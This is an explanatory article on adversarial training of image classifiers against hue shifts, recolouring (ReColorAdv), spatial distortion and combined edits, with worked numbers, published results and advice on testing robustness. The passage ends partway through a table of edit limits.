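# Adversarial training of image classifiers against colour, texture and generator-edited attacks, and how far the robustness transfers

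## Colour and texture attacks and how adversarial training works

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person still sees the original object. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates such pictures while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Most of the research concerns faint pixel noise. A smaller body of work applies the same method to visible changes in an object's colour, surface pattern or style, and tests whether resistance to one kind of change carries over to others.

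Faint noise is enough to make an image classifier err. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph of a robin that a network classifies correctly with 98.23% confidence. After an attack changes each pixel by at most 4 levels on a scale of 255, the picture looks the same to a viewer, but the network outputs a different class.

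### What the attacker may do

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that changes the classifier's output and is "visually similar" to the original. The output is easy to check, but a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception. Researchers therefore replace visual similarity with a threat model, the exact set of altered images that an attacker may produce from a given image. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, write the threat model as a function $t$. An attack on image $x$ succeeds if it finds some $\tilde{x}$ in $t(\{x\})$ that the classifier labels differently from $x$.

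The usual threat model limits how much an attacker can change the pixel values. A stored photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An Lp norm measures the size of the changes to these numbers. L-infinity is the largest single change, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L-infinity limit is 8, which means no number can change by more than 8.

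If a red car's door has pixels near (200, 30, 30), painting it blue might change them to (30, 30, 200). Two of the three numbers have moved by 170, about 21 times the limit of 8, yet people see a car in both pictures. The blue car is outside the set, so a network that withstands every change inside the set is not guaranteed to classify it correctly. Raising the limit to 170 would include the blue car, but also images with no recognisable object. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey.

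Images that are close in an Lp norm look alike, but so can images that are far apart in it. This can happen when colours change, and also when a whole photograph shifts sideways by one pixel. A viewer sees no difference after the shift, but the L2 distance is large.

### The families of attack

In the baseline attack, pixel noise, the attacker adds a separate small number to each pixel value and keeps the Lp norm of the whole change under a limit.

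An HSV shift changes the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, leaving the value channel, roughly brightness, unchanged. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) applied such shifts to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The accuracy of a VGG16 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel noise did little better, at 8.4%.

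Free recolouring can change different colours or regions in different ways. Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv applies one smooth, bounded colour-to-colour function to every pixel. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, instead recolour region by region, because uniform HSV shifts often give people and skies unnatural colours. They also describe an attack that removes a photograph's colour, then recolours it using a colourisation network tuned to cause an error.

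Texture and style transfer replace the surface pattern of a picture while roughly keeping its outlines, for instance by giving a cat the grain of tree bark. This changes the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which recolouring tends to preserve. Guo and colleagues also describe a physical version, in which the attacker applies an adversarial texture to a three-dimensional object that is then photographed.

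Generator-edited attacks use a network that generates images from internal codes. The attacker edits an image's code and decodes it, so a small edit can change pose, lighting or material all at once. The resulting image may look natural but belong to another class, so Hosseini and Poovendran exclude an early attack of this type from their own definition.

Spatial distortion keeps the colours and moves the pixels. The standard attack is StAdv, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Each pixel of the new image has a flow vector $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ that points to the spot in the original from which it takes its value. That spot usually lies between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones, and the blending makes the new image differentiable with respect to the flow. Gradient search can then minimise

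$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x, f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. $\mathcal{L}_{flow}$ adds up the differences between the flow vectors of adjacent pixels, so it penalises pulling neighbouring pixels apart much more than moving a whole patch together. The weight $\tau$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. On a small ResNet trained against L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10, StAdv succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for a strong pixel-noise attack. StAdv has no colour component, so it is useful for checking claims that colour training has brought general robustness.

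### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$, a number measuring how wrong the output is, small on average over images $x$ with true labels $y$. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average. For $n$ training images the objective reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(\theta,\; T(x_i;\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

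Here $\delta_i$ is the change made to image $x_i$, $T(x_i;\delta_i)$ is the changed image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. For pixel noise, which Mądry and colleagues studied, $T$ adds $\delta_i$ to the pixel values. For other edits, $\delta_i$ holds the edit's settings, such as a hue shift, the points of a colour function or a flow field.

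Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random starting $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Compute how the loss changes with $\delta$, take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it, and if the result has left the set, bring it back to the nearest allowed point: $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, T(x;\delta), y)\big)$. Repeat a fixed number of times.
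3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent on that loss.

The next batch needs a new search, because the weights have been updated and the worst change found for the old weights may now be harmless. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, so each weight update needed about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. Some developers use a milder procedure. Laidlaw and Feizi, for example, filled half of each batch with unaltered images.

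Danskin's theorem motivates updating on the images from step 3 to reduce the worst-case loss. It shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. It doesn't prove that the method works for real networks, which are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Experiments with pixel noise are reassuring, however. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Training does need a good search, because at larger perturbation limits, networks trained on a one-step attack fitted the narrow range of images it produced and showed no resistance to PGD. The network must also be large enough, because small networks trained against a strong attack output the same class for every image.

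The defender chooses the set $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula, and the trained network's robustness depends on that choice. Mądry and colleagues chose an L-infinity ball and suggested richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for later work. The colour and texture literature studies what happens when $\mathcal{S}$ contains recoloured, retextured or regenerated images, and how the network then handles images outside $\mathcal{S}$.

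### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Suppose a tester has ten images and two attacks, a hue shift and pixel noise. A tick means the classifier still outputs the right label.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| After hue attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| After noise attack | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

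Clean accuracy is 90%. Robust accuracy is 60% against the hue attack and 50% against the noise attack. Only images 4, 5 and 6 survive both, so union accuracy is 30%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, here 50%, and it equals that only when every image that survives the noise attack also survives the hue attack. The average of the two robust accuracies is 55%, which doesn't show how many images survive both attacks.

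Papers on attacks often report a success rate instead, which depends on which images are counted. If the attacker tries only the nine images that the classifier had right, the hue attack succeeds on three of them, or 33%, so the success rate and the robust accuracy of 60% do not add up to 100%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, formally define an adversary that picks, for each input, the worst change from the union of several sets. They consider a classifier's error rate against this adversary the natural measure for security, and union accuracy is one minus that rate. They also warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither. Union accuracy tends to be modest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports 47.0% on CIFAR-10 against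 three kinds of Lp noise, where simpler ways of combining the attacks in training reached at most 40.6%. Union accuracy does not cover an attacker who combines changes, such as a small rotation followed by noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove for a simple linear model that such a combination can be strictly stronger than either change alone.

Any robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images. Within the same limit of 8, it scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

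### The label has to stay true

Step 3 above reuses the original label, which is valid only if the edit hasn't changed the true label. Suppose an attack turns a lime yellow in a dataset that also has lemons. Training on the edited image teaches the network to call a lemon-like picture a lime, and a test that uses the image may count "lemon", a sensible answer, as an error.

Hosseini and Poovendran write the condition as $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$, where $\Omega$ is the human visual system. *SCOOTER* (2025), a paper on attacks without Lp limits, uses the probability $P_H(y \mid x)$ that people give image $x$ the label $y$, and requires the most probable label to be the same before and after the edit. Evaluating $\Omega$ or $P_H$ requires showing images to people, which a training loop cannot do millions of times.

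Attack designers therefore rely on rules of thumb. Hosseini and Poovendran appeal to "shape bias", people's tendency to name objects by shape before other properties. This argument is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include trucks, horses and ships, but weak where colour helps define the class, as with traffic lights or ripening fruit. Shamsabadi and colleagues leave the colours of people unchanged and keep those of vegetation, water and sky within natural ranges, which protects the image's appearance more directly than its label.

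Human studies help if they test whether people still recognise the object. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers StAdv images next to the originals for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic, but did not ask what the object was. The workers chose the altered image 47.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SCOOTER* also lists, among the informal requirements in earlier work, that people should not notice the modification at all. This is stricter than a colour attack needs, because a blue frog looks odd but is still a frog. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing image-based methods and concluded that the field needed more human evaluation.

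Lp limits don't give full protection either. Mądry and colleagues noted that some L2 changes to handwritten digits could confuse a human, even at sizes their network still handled quite well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) looked for what it calls invalid adversarial data. Three members of the research group relabelled by hand all 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a standard attack suite had used to fool their best network, along with the clean originals.

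### Random augmentation, worst-of-k and optimised attacks

Many papers describe "training on" altered images, but the phrase covers methods of very different strength. Random augmentation picks an edit at random and trains on the result. Worst-of-k training draws k random edits and trains on the one with the highest loss. Training on an optimised attack uses the gradient to search for the worst edit, as in the PGD loop. Random augmentation lowers the average loss over the set of possible edits, while worst-of-k and PGD training try to lower the maximum loss. Hosseini and Poovendran retrained a network on randomly colour-shifted images, which is random augmentation.

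Engstrom and colleagues compared augmentation and worst-of-10 training on the same set of edits, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image. Like colour edits, these have only a few settings, in this case the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. The strongest test tried all 775 combinations on a grid of these settings.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one random edit | CIFAR-10, worst on grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst on grid |
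|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |

Augmentation made CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to random edits, but the worst edit still fooled them on about four images in ten. On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under the worst edit by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by ten. Worst-of-10 training did better on all of these measures but took roughly six times as long.

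Gradient search did worse than random sampling on rotations and shifts. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD over the rotation and shift settings left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random draws brought it down to 20.1%. The loss surface over so few settings was full of low local peaks where the search got stuck. A hue shift has even fewer settings, and Laidlaw and Feizi found the HSV conversion awkward to differentiate, so sampling is probably the safer search there too. But ReColorAdv's colour function in RGB has 25 × 25 × 25 grid points with three values each, or nearly 47,000 numbers, which is far too many to search with random draws.

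The same problem arises in evaluation. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 85.9% against gradient search but 58.9% against grid search, so testing with gradient search alone would have overstated its robustness.

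## Training on shifted and recoloured images

Sampling is enough to find a harmful HSV shift, but ReColorAdv needs a gradient search. If that search stops too early, the trained network can look far more robust than it is.

### The HSV shift

HSV describes a colour by its place on the colour wheel (hue), its vividness (saturation) and the largest of its red, green and blue numbers (value). Each runs from 0 to 1. Hosseini and Poovendran draw one hue shift $\delta_H$ and one saturation shift $\delta_S$ for the whole image and apply them to every pixel:

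$$x_H^* = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1,\qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^* = x_V$$

Hue wraps around because the colour wheel is a circle. Saturation is limited to values from 0 (grey) to 1 (fully vivid). Shifting each pixel by its own random amount would give the attacker more freedom but would cover the picture in visible noise.

A red pixel with RGB values (200, 50, 50) has a hue of 0 and a value of 200/255. Its saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers divided by the largest, or 150/200 = 0.75. Moving the hue by a third of the wheel while keeping saturation and value fixed swaps the red and green numbers, which gives a green pixel, (50, 200, 50). Both channels change by 150/255, nearly 19 times the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. An object's outline survives because all its red pixels change in the same way.

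The picture's brightness changes a little, even though the value channel doesn't. The standard weights for converting colour to greyscale (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green, 0.114 for blue) give about 95 for the red pixel and 138 for the green one. Grey pixels have no hue, but software usually records their hue as 0, so a positive saturation shift gives every grey pixel in the image the same tint. For example, a white truck and the grey wall behind it both come out slightly green, or both slightly purple.

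Hosseini and Poovendran try up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image and stop at the first one that makes the network mislabel it. For each trial, they draw a hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation (vividness) shift from the interval $[-i/1000,\ i/1000]$, where $i$ is the trial number counted from 0. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and later trials allow larger saturation shifts. This order favours small saturation shifts, because large ones make a picture look either grey or garish.

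The first trial fooled an ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of images, and the full search reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. The attack can also aim for a particular wrong label. It succeeded in 35.4% of such attempts on images the network had classified correctly, or about three of the nine possible wrong labels per image on average.

Networks trained on pixel noise have no protection against changes of this size. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine models while rotating the hue of whole images in steps of 36 degrees. The model trained with PGD under an L-infinity limit lost the most accuracy. The paper argues that noise training makes a network rely less on fine texture and therefore more on colour. That is plausible, but the hue test alone can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that hue-rotated images lie outside the training set.

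### Training on random shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran then trained a VGG16 on both original and colour-shifted CIFAR-10 images. In each epoch (one pass through the training set) they drew the hue shift uniformly from the whole colour wheel and the saturation shift uniformly from −1 to 1. Accuracy under the 1,000-trial attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while accuracy on the original images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

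This is a large gain for a method that adds little computation. But under random augmentation, a shift that rarely causes an error has little influence on the weights, and the attacker needs only one error. Suppose a network mislabels a given image under a fraction $p$ of the shifts. If the trials were independent draws from the same distribution, the network would classify the image correctly in all 1,000 with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. That is about 0.004% for $p$ = 1% and 37% for $p$ = 0.1%. An image therefore counts towards the 69.1% only if the network is right on almost all shifts. The network was right on the original but wrong on at least one shifted version for about another 21% of the test set, which is the difference between clean and attacked accuracy.

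Worst-of-k training, which beat augmentation on rotations, would concentrate on those failures. Hosseini and Poovendran did not try it for colour. The 69.1% comes from one low-compute recipe, and training on hue shifts could probably do better.

The training shifts were also slightly mismatched to the attack used in the test. Half of them changed saturation by more than 0.5, and only a tenth changed it by 0.1 or less. The attack widens its interval gradually, so only about 15% of its 1,000 trials change saturation by more than 0.5, and about a third change it by 0.1 or less. A developer who wanted the best score against this attack would train more often on small saturation changes. Keeping the wider range might be better for general robustness to colour, but the classifier would then have to be tested on that range too.

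*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, adds a little evidence about searching for the worst hue. It uses SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The thesis trains a network to change a photograph's hue and background colour according to a setting $\delta$, then trains classifiers on the network's output. Classifiers trained with a search for challenging settings did marginally better than the baselines, and those trained with the edits as plain augmentation did worse. SVHN contains house numbers in many colours, so the baselines had already learned to handle most hues. Colour training helps more on a dataset where each class tends to appear in a few typical colours.

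Hosseini and Poovendran caution that augmentation can make a network robust without teaching it anything more general about objects, and they expected their own network to remain vulnerable to other semantic edits.

### How ReColorAdv changes colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv applies the same colour function $f$ to every pixel, so two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, wherever they are in the picture. The function can change different colours in different ways, such as turning reds slightly orange while making blues darker. An HSV shift is the special case in which $f$ adds one constant to every hue and another to every saturation.

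The attack stores $f$ as a finite grid of points in colour space, and the attacker can adjust the new colour at each point. In RGB the grid has 25 points along each axis. Most pixel colours fall between grid points, so the attack uses trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding grid cube, with nearer corners weighing more. If the points are evenly spaced, they are about 10.6 levels apart. Counting from 0, the pixel (200, 50, 50) then lies between points 18 and 19 on the red axis and between 4 and 5 on the other two, and its nearest corner has a weight of about 41%. Because the average changes smoothly with the corner colours, the attacker can compute how each one affects the classifier's loss and adjust them all by gradient steps.

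The first of two restrictions that keep the result looking natural is a limit on how far any colour may move along each channel. In RGB the limit is 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. This is three times the usual limit for pixel noise, and Laidlaw and Feizi justify it by noting that people notice a uniform change less than a scattered one. It is still much tighter than the limit on an HSV shift. The red pixel can become (175, 75, 50) but not (50, 200, 50).

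The second restriction makes similar colours change in similar ways. The attack adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring grid points, the difference between their changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{smooth}(f)=\sum_{g_j}\ \sum_{g_k\in\mathcal{N}(g_j)}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2$$

Here $g_j$ is a grid point and $\mathcal{N}(g_j)$ the set of its neighbours. A function that moves all colours by the same amount scores zero. One that lightens green while darkening yellow-green scores high. The full search minimises

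$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f,x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{smooth}(f),\qquad \lambda=0.05,$$

and clips any colour that passes its limit. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the margin by which the true label's score exceeds the highest other score, and it is zero once another label wins.

The smoothness term matters because the RGB grid has nearly 47,000 settings, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers. Without the term, an attacker could change each pixel almost independently in a picture whose pixels all have clearly different colours, because each pixel would fall in its own region of the grid. ReColorAdv would then be close to pixel noise with a limit of 25.

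### Why CIELUV, and the trouble with HSV

Laidlaw and Feizi preferred to define $f$ in CIELUV, a colour space that represents brightness with one number, L, and colour with two others, U and V. Distances in CIELUV roughly match the differences people see, unlike distances in RGB. One of their example pictures had bright green patches when attacked in RGB but looked realistic when attacked in CIELUV. The CIELUV attack was also stronger, reducing an undefended network's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for the RGB version.

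The CIELUV grid has 16 points for brightness and 32 for each colour axis. With more brightness points, the attack sometimes changed light and dark shades of the same colour very differently, for instance turning the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

The limit in CIELUV is 0.06 per channel after rescaling to the range 0 to 1, a figure later papers often quote. For brightness, this is 6 units out of 100. For U and V, the appendix gives it as 3 units, but its own rescaling formula, $(U+100)/200$, makes it 12. Anyone reproducing the attack should therefore work on the rescaled values and check which limit the code applies.

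HSV is awkward for gradient search because the conversion from RGB has jumps. Raising the red channel of the grey pixel (128, 128, 128) by one level gives a hue of 0, while raising green instead gives a hue of 1/3. These two greys are nearly identical but a third of the colour wheel apart, so the gradient near grey is of little use. Laidlaw and Feizi avoided this with an approximate version of HSV shaped like a hexagonal pyramid. The attack using it was the strongest in their comparison of colour spaces, leaving an undefended network at 2.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for CIELUV in searches of the same length. They still chose CIELUV because its distances match human vision better.

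The jumps matter less for a plain hue shift. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) optimises hue and saturation by gradient steps from a random starting point. This is workable because the attacker converts the image to HSV once, adds the shift, and needs gradients only for the conversion back to RGB, where each colour channel is piecewise linear in hue. Gradient search could still get trapped at local peaks, as it did on rotations.

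### The 2019 training recipe

Laidlaw and Feizi took a ResNet-32 that already classified CIFAR-10 well and trained it adversarially for 50 more epochs. Each batch of 500 images was half originals and half recoloured ones. They searched for each recoloured image with 100 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 during training, and with 300 steps at test time. Both times they kept the image from the step with the lowest attack loss.

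An attack needs enough steps to reach its limit at the chosen step size. Adam moves each setting by roughly its learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001, 100 steps can move a colour by about 0.1, which is more than the CIELUV limit of 0.06. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step recipe for pixel noise leaves a similar margin. Ten steps of Adam at the same rate would move a colour by only about 0.01, a sixth of the way to the limit.

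Each weight update needs 100 gradient passes over half the batch in addition to the ordinary pass, so training takes about 50 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with eight times for the seven-step noise recipe.

Training on the CIELUV recolouring attack raised accuracy under that attack from 3.0% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 88.7%. A network trained the same way on pixel noise did slightly better against recolouring, at 50.6%, so training on an attack doesn't guarantee the best defence against it. This may be partly because, once the network mislabels an image, making the error worse no longer improves the attack's loss, and the remaining steps only smooth the colours. The training images may therefore be only just misclassified, whereas adversarial training is meant to use the allowed image with the highest training loss. Laidlaw and Feizi did not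 test this explanation.

The recolour-trained network scored 50.2% when the attack used 100 search steps at test time and 45.8% when it used 300. Since the longer search lowered the score, even the 300-step figure may be somewhat too high.

### Overfitting to a ten-step attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, show how large this error can become. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against recolouring with a limit of 0.04 and ten search steps. It scored 86.62% when tested with the same ten steps, but 39.11% with 100 steps.

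Both tests used a limit of 0.04, so the attacker could choose from the same images and the 47.5-point drop came entirely from the longer search. Dai and colleagues also tested at 0.06, the limit from 2019, where accuracy fell to 21.75%. The drop from 86.62% to 21.75% therefore combines the effects of the longer search and the larger limit.

| Accuracy (%) of recolour-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | No added penalty | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 1 |
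|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.88 | 94.18 | 94.13 |
| Limit 0.04, 10 search steps | 86.62 | – | – |
| Limit 0.04, 100 search steps | 39.11 | 71.36 | 72.92 |
| Limit 0.06, 100 search steps | 21.75 | 64.39 | 66.02 |

(The last row counts only images that survive the attack at both limits.)

The network had learned to withstand the images that ten steps could reach. It may classify correctly within the small region that a short search explores and fail beyond it, much as networks trained on a one-step noise attack do. Or training may have caused gradient masking, where the loss gradients near the original image point in unhelpful directions, which slows the search without removing the harmful colours. The drop to 39.11% shows that a longer gradient search still found many harmful colours, so the gradients were not useless, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the two causes.

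The problem was not visible in clean accuracy (first row of the table). The choice of checkpoint may have made it worse. Dai and colleagues kept the network from the epoch with the highest accuracy against the training attack. If they measured that accuracy with ten steps, this rule would favour the epoch at which the network had overfitted most to the ten-step search.

The penalty in the other columns is variation regularisation. It adds to the training loss the largest distance between the network's outputs for any two allowed versions of an image:

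$$\lambda \max_{x',\,x''\in S(x)}\ \big\|h(x')-h(x'')\big\|_2$$

$S(x)$ is the set of allowed recolourings and $h$ gives the network's scores for all classes. To estimate the maximum, the developer searches for two colour functions at once, increasing the difference between the network's outputs while the smoothness term constrains both functions. The penalty doesn't use the label. With λ = 1, accuracy against a 100-step attack rose from 39.11% to 72.92%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

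This is a surprisingly good trade-off, since the same penalty usually lowered clean accuracy by several points in pixel-noise training. Training with the penalty takes up to three times as much computation as adversarial training when both searches use the same number of steps. The 72.92% was measured against an attack using 100 gradient steps, and a different kind of search could still lower it.

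### How to test a colour-trained network

The 2019 and 2022 results suggest several ways to find out how far a reported robust accuracy lies above the true worst case.

The check that takes the least computation is to lengthen the search. A tester can run the same attack with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, keeping the limit fixed, and plot the accuracy. The tester should report the accuracy where the curve flattens. A steep fall between the number of steps used in training and ten times that number indicates the kind of overfitting reported in 2022. The tester should also check the step size, since many tiny steps may never reach the edge of the allowed set.

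Restarts address a different failure, in which the search gets stuck at a poor local maximum. The tester starts the search from several random colour functions within the limit and counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. Averaging accuracy over the runs would overstate robustness, because an attacker can keep the best attempt.

For an HSV shift, a grid is simpler and more thorough than either. Thirty-six hues and 21 saturation levels give 756 versions of each image, and each version needs one run of the classifier and no gradients. A coarse grid can miss failures, though. If a network fails only within a band of hues 3.6 degrees wide, a grid with 10-degree steps has a 36% chance of landing in the band, while one with one-degree steps always does. A thousand random hues would almost certainly include one in the band. Halving the spacing until accuracy stops falling is a reasonable rule,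 and the unshifted image should be among the versions tried.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) combines grid search with certification. Its method, Semantify-NN, allows existing tools for certifying robustness to Lp noise to work on changes in hue, saturation and lightness. For a given image, the tool proves that no change up to some size can alter the label, and the grid search finds a larger change that does. The smallest change that alters the label lies between these two sizes. The paper notes that the grid search does not find this smallest change.

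A score under random colour changes cannot replace any of these searches, because it measures how a network performs under typical changes, and the worst change may do far more damage, as it did with rotations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, includes a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation change that multiplies by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Multiplying leaves grey pixels grey, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran add to the saturation, so the two sets of images differ.

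A grid search over ReColorAdv's 47,000 settings is impossible, but a gradient-free search can use a much coarser colour function. With three points per axis there are 27 grid points and 81 settings, few enough for a search that tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Every function on the coarse grid also exists on the 25-point grid, since the coarse points are among the fine ones. If this restricted search fools the network on an image where the full gradient search failed, the gradient search has missed an available attack, and gradient masking is a likely cause. Dai and colleagues report a check of this type for pixel noise. Against one of their regularised networks, a first gradient attack left 51.56% accuracy and a second lowered it to 48.84%. A gradient-free attack then failed to lower it further, which they took as a sign that the regularisation penalty wasn't masking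 gradients. Their recolouring tests used 100 gradient steps.

Another easy test is to drop the smoothness term and raise the limit until the attack can turn every colour into the same grey. No classifier can recognise a uniform grey square, so accuracy on ten balanced classes should fall to about 10% or lower. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault, and its results at smaller limits are unreliable too.

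None of this helps if the attacker uses a colour change outside the set. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) separates a picture into brightness and colour, then shifts only the colour slightly sideways, as StAdv does. Two pixels with the same original colour can receive different new ones, which no single colour function can do. The milder version, which moves colour by less than one pixel, fooled an ordinary ResNet50 on 88.8% of colourful CIFAR-10 images, and the unrestricted version on 98.1%. The edit is hard to see: in a study with 77 participants, people judged the altered picture the same as the original 77.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for two identical pictures. Neither of the two training recipes above includes this attack.

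### Colour training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tends to treat recolouring as one threat among several, and a developer may not encounter it until after the classifier is trained. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume that a company has already trained its classifier against one attack when researchers publish another. Retraining from scratch against every known attack takes a lot of computation, so they train for 100 epochs on the first attack and then fine-tune for 10 epochs when a new one arrives. Naive fine-tuning makes the network lose some of its robustness to the old attack.

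Their remedy is a relative of the 2022 penalty. Variation regularisation compares two altered images with each other, and the new version compares the altered image with the original:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\ \big\|h(x')-h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

$C(x_i)$ is the set of images that the current attack allows, and $m$ is the number of training images. Since one of the two images is fixed, the search is simpler and uses a single step. The penalty is motivated by a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. This gap is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the network's outputs, plus a sampling term. A network whose outputs barely move under either attack therefore has similar losses under both. When the company faced L2 noise, StAdv and recolouring in sequence, adding the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points.

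For recolouring they used the 2019 limit of 0.06, and they generated all training attacks with ten steps. The 2022 network had overfitted to attacks of that length, at a smaller limit. The penalty may help here, as its predecessor did, but any robustness figure for recolouring from such training is only as reliable as the longer attack used to test it.

Colour training has also been applied to robots. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies attacks that shine a spotlight on the scene in front of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Training on altered colours can protect against the attack, but a robot that has learned to ignore colour will fail if it is told to pick up the red block. The paper's method, ChromaGuard, therefore varies the value, saturation, contrast and sharpness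 of the training images widely but leaves hue unchanged. This is nearly the reverse of the HSV shift, which changes hue and holds value fixed.

On a task that depended on colour, the robot succeeded in 88.8% of attempts under attack. When the researchers held value fixed as well, success dropped to 60.0% under attack and was only 67.5% without one. With sharpness held fixed, the robot succeeded in 97.5% of attempts without an attack but 62.5% under the spotlight. Narrower ranges for value and saturation did worst, at 45.0% under attack. Without an attack, the robot never grasped an object of the wrong colour in any of these variants. The results come from one task and one model, SmolVLA, and a physical task is not image classification. They suggest that where hue is part of the answer, a developer can keep it unchanged in training and still gain robustness to lighting, provided the other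 properties vary enough.

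## Training on several edits combined with pixel perturbations

An attacker can tint, darken and slightly tilt a photograph, then add pixel noise. A network that withstands each of these changes alone may fail when they are combined. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained networks on recolouring together with other attacks. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) built an attack that applies up to six edits in sequence, and added a search for the most harmful order. They then trained networks on the resulting images, a method they call generalized adversarial training.

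### The six edits and their limits

Each of the first five edits has a single setting for the whole picture, while the noise has a separate number for every pixel value. Channel values here run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | What it does | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds one angle to every hue | −π to π, the whole colour wheel |
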